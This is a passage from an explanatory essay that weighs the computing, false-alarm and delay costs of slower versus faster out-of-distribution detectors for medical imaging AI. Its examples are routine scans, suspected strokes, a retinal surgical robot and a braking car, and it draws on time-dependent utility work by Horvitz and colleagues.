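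If 1 in 200 scans is OOD and the slower detector's detection rate is 4 percentage points higher, it catches one more OOD scan per 5,000. The faster detector processes those 5,000 scans in 10 seconds, while the slower one takes about 42 hours, or 30 seconds per scan. The slower detector's running time is harmless if each scan has at least 30 seconds of slack.

The false alarms cost more than the computing. Of the 5,000 scans, 4,975 are in-distribution, so a false alarm rate one percentage point higher means about 50 additional reviews. At 10 minutes each, these take more than eight hours of a radiologist's time and cost about $1,660, while the 42 hours of computing cost $83. Together they cost about $1,740, so the slower detector is worth using if preventing one miss is worth more than that.

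A miss may well do enough harm to justify the slower detector. Suppose one miss in 20 leads to a wrong treatment that does $50,000 worth of harm, and the other 19 do none because a doctor notices the mistake. The average harm is then $2,500 per miss, which is enough. If only 1 scan in 2,000 were OOD, however, each extra catch would require ten times as many scans, and the average harm would have to exceed $17,000 per miss to justify the slower detector.

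The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If both detectors had the same rate, the slower one would only have to recover its $83 computing cost. If its rate were one percentage point lower, it would save the hospital money even if it caught no extra out-of-distribution scans. For the fairest comparison, the hospital should set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on its own scans and measure ΔR there, instead of relying on AUROC. The whole difference between the detectors then appears in ΔR.

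### When the value of acting declines

The harm of a delay, *D*, is zero only if the delay fits within the available slack. Some emergencies have no slack, because treatment becomes less valuable with every second. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, studied how long a computer should keep calculating in such emergencies.

To measure the harm of waiting, they propose asking a decision maker to imagine a treatment that would either end the emergency at once or cause an instant, painless death. The decision maker then says what risk of death would make this gamble exactly as attractive as ordinary treatment at a given time. If someone would accept a risk of up to 1% to avoid ordinary treatment after five minutes, and up to 1.3% to avoid it after ten, then the extra five minutes are as bad as a 0.3% risk of death, or 3,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million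 chances of death). That is 10 micromorts per second, so waiting 30 seconds for a detector would be as bad as 300 micromorts.

Horvitz and Rutledge describe the decline in value, or utility, with two simple formulas. It can fall by a constant amount per second or by a constant proportion:

u(t) = u(0) − ct  or  u(t) = u(0) · e^(−kt)

The experimental program Protos calculates the probability of a disease from a patient's symptoms. It starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it step by step. Before each step, it estimates how much a more precise answer would improve the choice of treatment and subtracts the harm from the delay. When the result is zero or negative, it stops and recommends a treatment.

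In one example, a patient with very low blood pressure had either heart failure or too little blood. These need opposite treatments, removing fluid for heart failure and giving it for too little blood. With the usual rate of decline for heart failure, *k* = 0.001, Protos calculated for 115 seconds. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure, the program raised *k* to 0.008 and stopped after 30 seconds. It recommended treatment for heart failure both times. In another example, a severe breathing problem, Protos stopped after 20 seconds in the more urgent version and after 40 in the less urgent one.

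If *t* is in seconds, a delay of 30 seconds removes 3% of the treatment's value at the usual rate and 21% at the higher one. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, because Rutledge supplied the medical judgements himself. Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes in the assumed rate could change the recommended treatment, so a hospital that applies the inequality to emergencies should try several rates.

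The same formula gives the longest delay worth accepting from a slower OOD detector. Suppose a patient's treatment can't start until the detector has finished, and the patient would lose the treatment's entire value if the detector missed an OOD input. With the invented figures above, the slower detector prevents a miss in 0.02% of cases, so the delay must reduce the treatment's value by less than 0.02%. That limits the delay to 0.2 seconds if *k* = 0.001 and 0.025 seconds if *k* = 0.008. If a miss did ten times as much harm, for example by leading to a dangerous treatment, the limits would be about 2 and 0.25 seconds. The limits are short because OOD inputs are so rare that even a slow decline in value outweighs the extra catches.

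Delay can also change which decision is best. Suppose treatment has a benefit of 9 units for a patient who has the disease and a harm of 1 unit for a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If the benefit falls to 4 units during the delay, the threshold rises to 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A patient with a 15% probability of disease should therefore be treated at the start but not after the delay.

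Similarly, alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots in the brain, helps less when patients receive it later. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites a combined analysis of nine trials with 6,756 patients. Alteplase raised the odds of a good outcome by about 75% if patients received it within three hours, but only by about 26% between three and four and a half hours. The relative increase in fatal bleeding was similar in both periods.

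Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, distinguish delays whose harm rises steadily from those with a fixed deadline and those with an uncertain deadline, which the decision maker can describe only with probabilities. The pattern affects how much harm the 42 hours of waiting in the example would do. If harm rises at a constant rate, only the total wait matters, so 5,000 waits of 30 seconds are as bad as 500 waits of five minutes. If each case has a 60-second deadline, only the 500 long waits do harm.

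Horvitz and Seiver measure urgency by the expected loss from delay, averaged over everything that might be wrong with the patient, so the most probable diagnosis is a poor guide to how long a scan can wait. In one of their examples, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably has a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. But there is a 10% probability of bleeding inside the skull, where speed matters a great deal. If a minute's delay reduced the chance of survival by one percentage point, but only in patients with such bleeding, the expected loss would be 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 micromorts.

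### A routine scan

A routine scan has an uncertain deadline, because nobody knows exactly when a radiologist will open it. Suppose this happens at a random time, on average 40 minutes after the scan arrives, and that opening is equally likely at every moment until then. The radiologist opens 1.2% of scans within the first 30 seconds and has to wait for the detector. Averaged over all scans, the wait is

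30 − 2,400 · (1 − e^(−30/2,400)) ≈ 0.19 seconds

The 5,000 scans thus take 42 hours to process, but the radiologist waits for only about 60 of them, for a total of about 16 minutes. Little of that time is lost, since the radiologist can open another scan first. The second and third premises clearly hold, as long as the detector has enough capacity to prevent a long queue.

A hospital's choice depends on how many more out-of-distribution scans the slower detector catches and how many false alarms it raises. For head CTs, the 12.7-second diffusion detector is worth considering if moderately noisy scans reach the diagnostic model and affect its answers. Otherwise, the 0.6-second transformer may be enough.

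### A suspected stroke

A suspected stroke is a harder case, because the brain is losing tissue while the detector runs. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites an estimate that a typical stroke with a blocked large artery destroys 1.9 million neurons per minute, or nearly a million in 30 seconds.

Two other estimates of the effect on patients are lower than those given earlier. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment*, a Dutch modelling study, estimates that removing the clot one minute sooner gains a patient 1.4 days of life without disability, a gain worth €242 when the costs of care are included. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment*, a Chinese modelling study, estimates that patients lose 165 healthy days per hour of delay, or about 2.75 per minute. By these estimates, a 30-second delay would make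 each patient who has the operation lose between 0.7 and 1.4 days.

Suppose a hospital holds back every result until the 30-second detector has finished, so every operation starts 30 seconds later. Suppose also that 12.5% of scans show a large blockage, the share used in the FDA research described earlier, and that all of these patients have the operation. There are then 625 operations per 5,000 scans. These patients lose a total of between about 440 and 860 healthy days because of the delay, and the detector catches one more OOD scan in return.

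That catch is very unlikely to be worth so much. If a miss harms only patients who have a blockage, it harms one patient in eight, and each of them would have to lose about 10 to 19 years of healthy life for the slower detector to do as much good as harm. In the Chinese model, patients who had the operation in the fourth hour could expect only about 3.6 years of healthy life, so under these assumptions the slower detector does more harm than good.

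The hospital can avoid most of this harm by sending the alert at once and recalling it if the detector flags the scan. Preparing for the operation usually takes long enough for a doctor to look at the scan again. The slower detector would then cause almost no harm, and it would catch unusual scans that the faster one would miss.

Holding back the alert could also undo part of the diagnostic software's benefit. *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* (2025) compared patients before and after a hospital introduced software that looks for blocked arteries and notifies the team. With the software, patients were operated on sooner after their scans and had better outcomes. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the software was responsible, but if it was, the benefit came from sending the alert early.

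### A surgical robot

The argument's second premise fails for the robot that guides a needle towards the retina, because a detector that takes 30 seconds responds far too late. The slower detector prevents fewer injuries than the faster one, so ΔR in the inequality is negative. It stays negative however much harm each miss causes, and greater harm only strengthens the case against the slower detector.

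Stopping the robot until each check is complete could keep it from acting too early, but one second of movement would then take 35 minutes, because the probe produces 70 groups of signals per second and each takes 30 seconds to check. A slow detector could still be useful before the needle enters the eye, for example to check test signals from the probe.

### When the faster, weaker detector is safer

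In a car, a faster detector can prevent more accidents even if it misses more. Yuhas and colleagues point out that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres while a detector runs for one second, but only 2.8 metres if the detector takes 100 ms.

Suppose the car needs another 55 metres to brake. It can stop for an unfamiliar obstacle at least 58 metres away with the fast detector, or at least 83 metres away with the slow one. If obstacles come into view at random distances between 50 and 100 metres, the car can stop in time for 84% of them with the fast detector and 34% with the slow one.

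| | Fast detector | Slow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles recognised | 80% | 95% |
| Obstacles far enough away to stop | 84% | 34% |
| Accidents prevented | 67% | 32% |

The recognition rates are invented, but even if the slow detector recognised every obstacle, it would prevent only 34% of the accidents, fewer than the fast detector. A test that measures detection on recorded images would wrongly rank the slow detector higher.

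The same can happen in a clinic where nothing moves quickly. Suppose 100 patients have retinal photographs that are too poor to use. A simple check catches 80 of them while the patients are still in the chair, and the operator takes new photographs. The other 20 patients receive an unreliable result. A more accurate detector that runs overnight catches 95, but those patients have to come back. If a third of them don't, about 32 never get a usable photograph. With the five the detector missed, about 37 patients end up without a reliable result, compared with 20 for the simple check.
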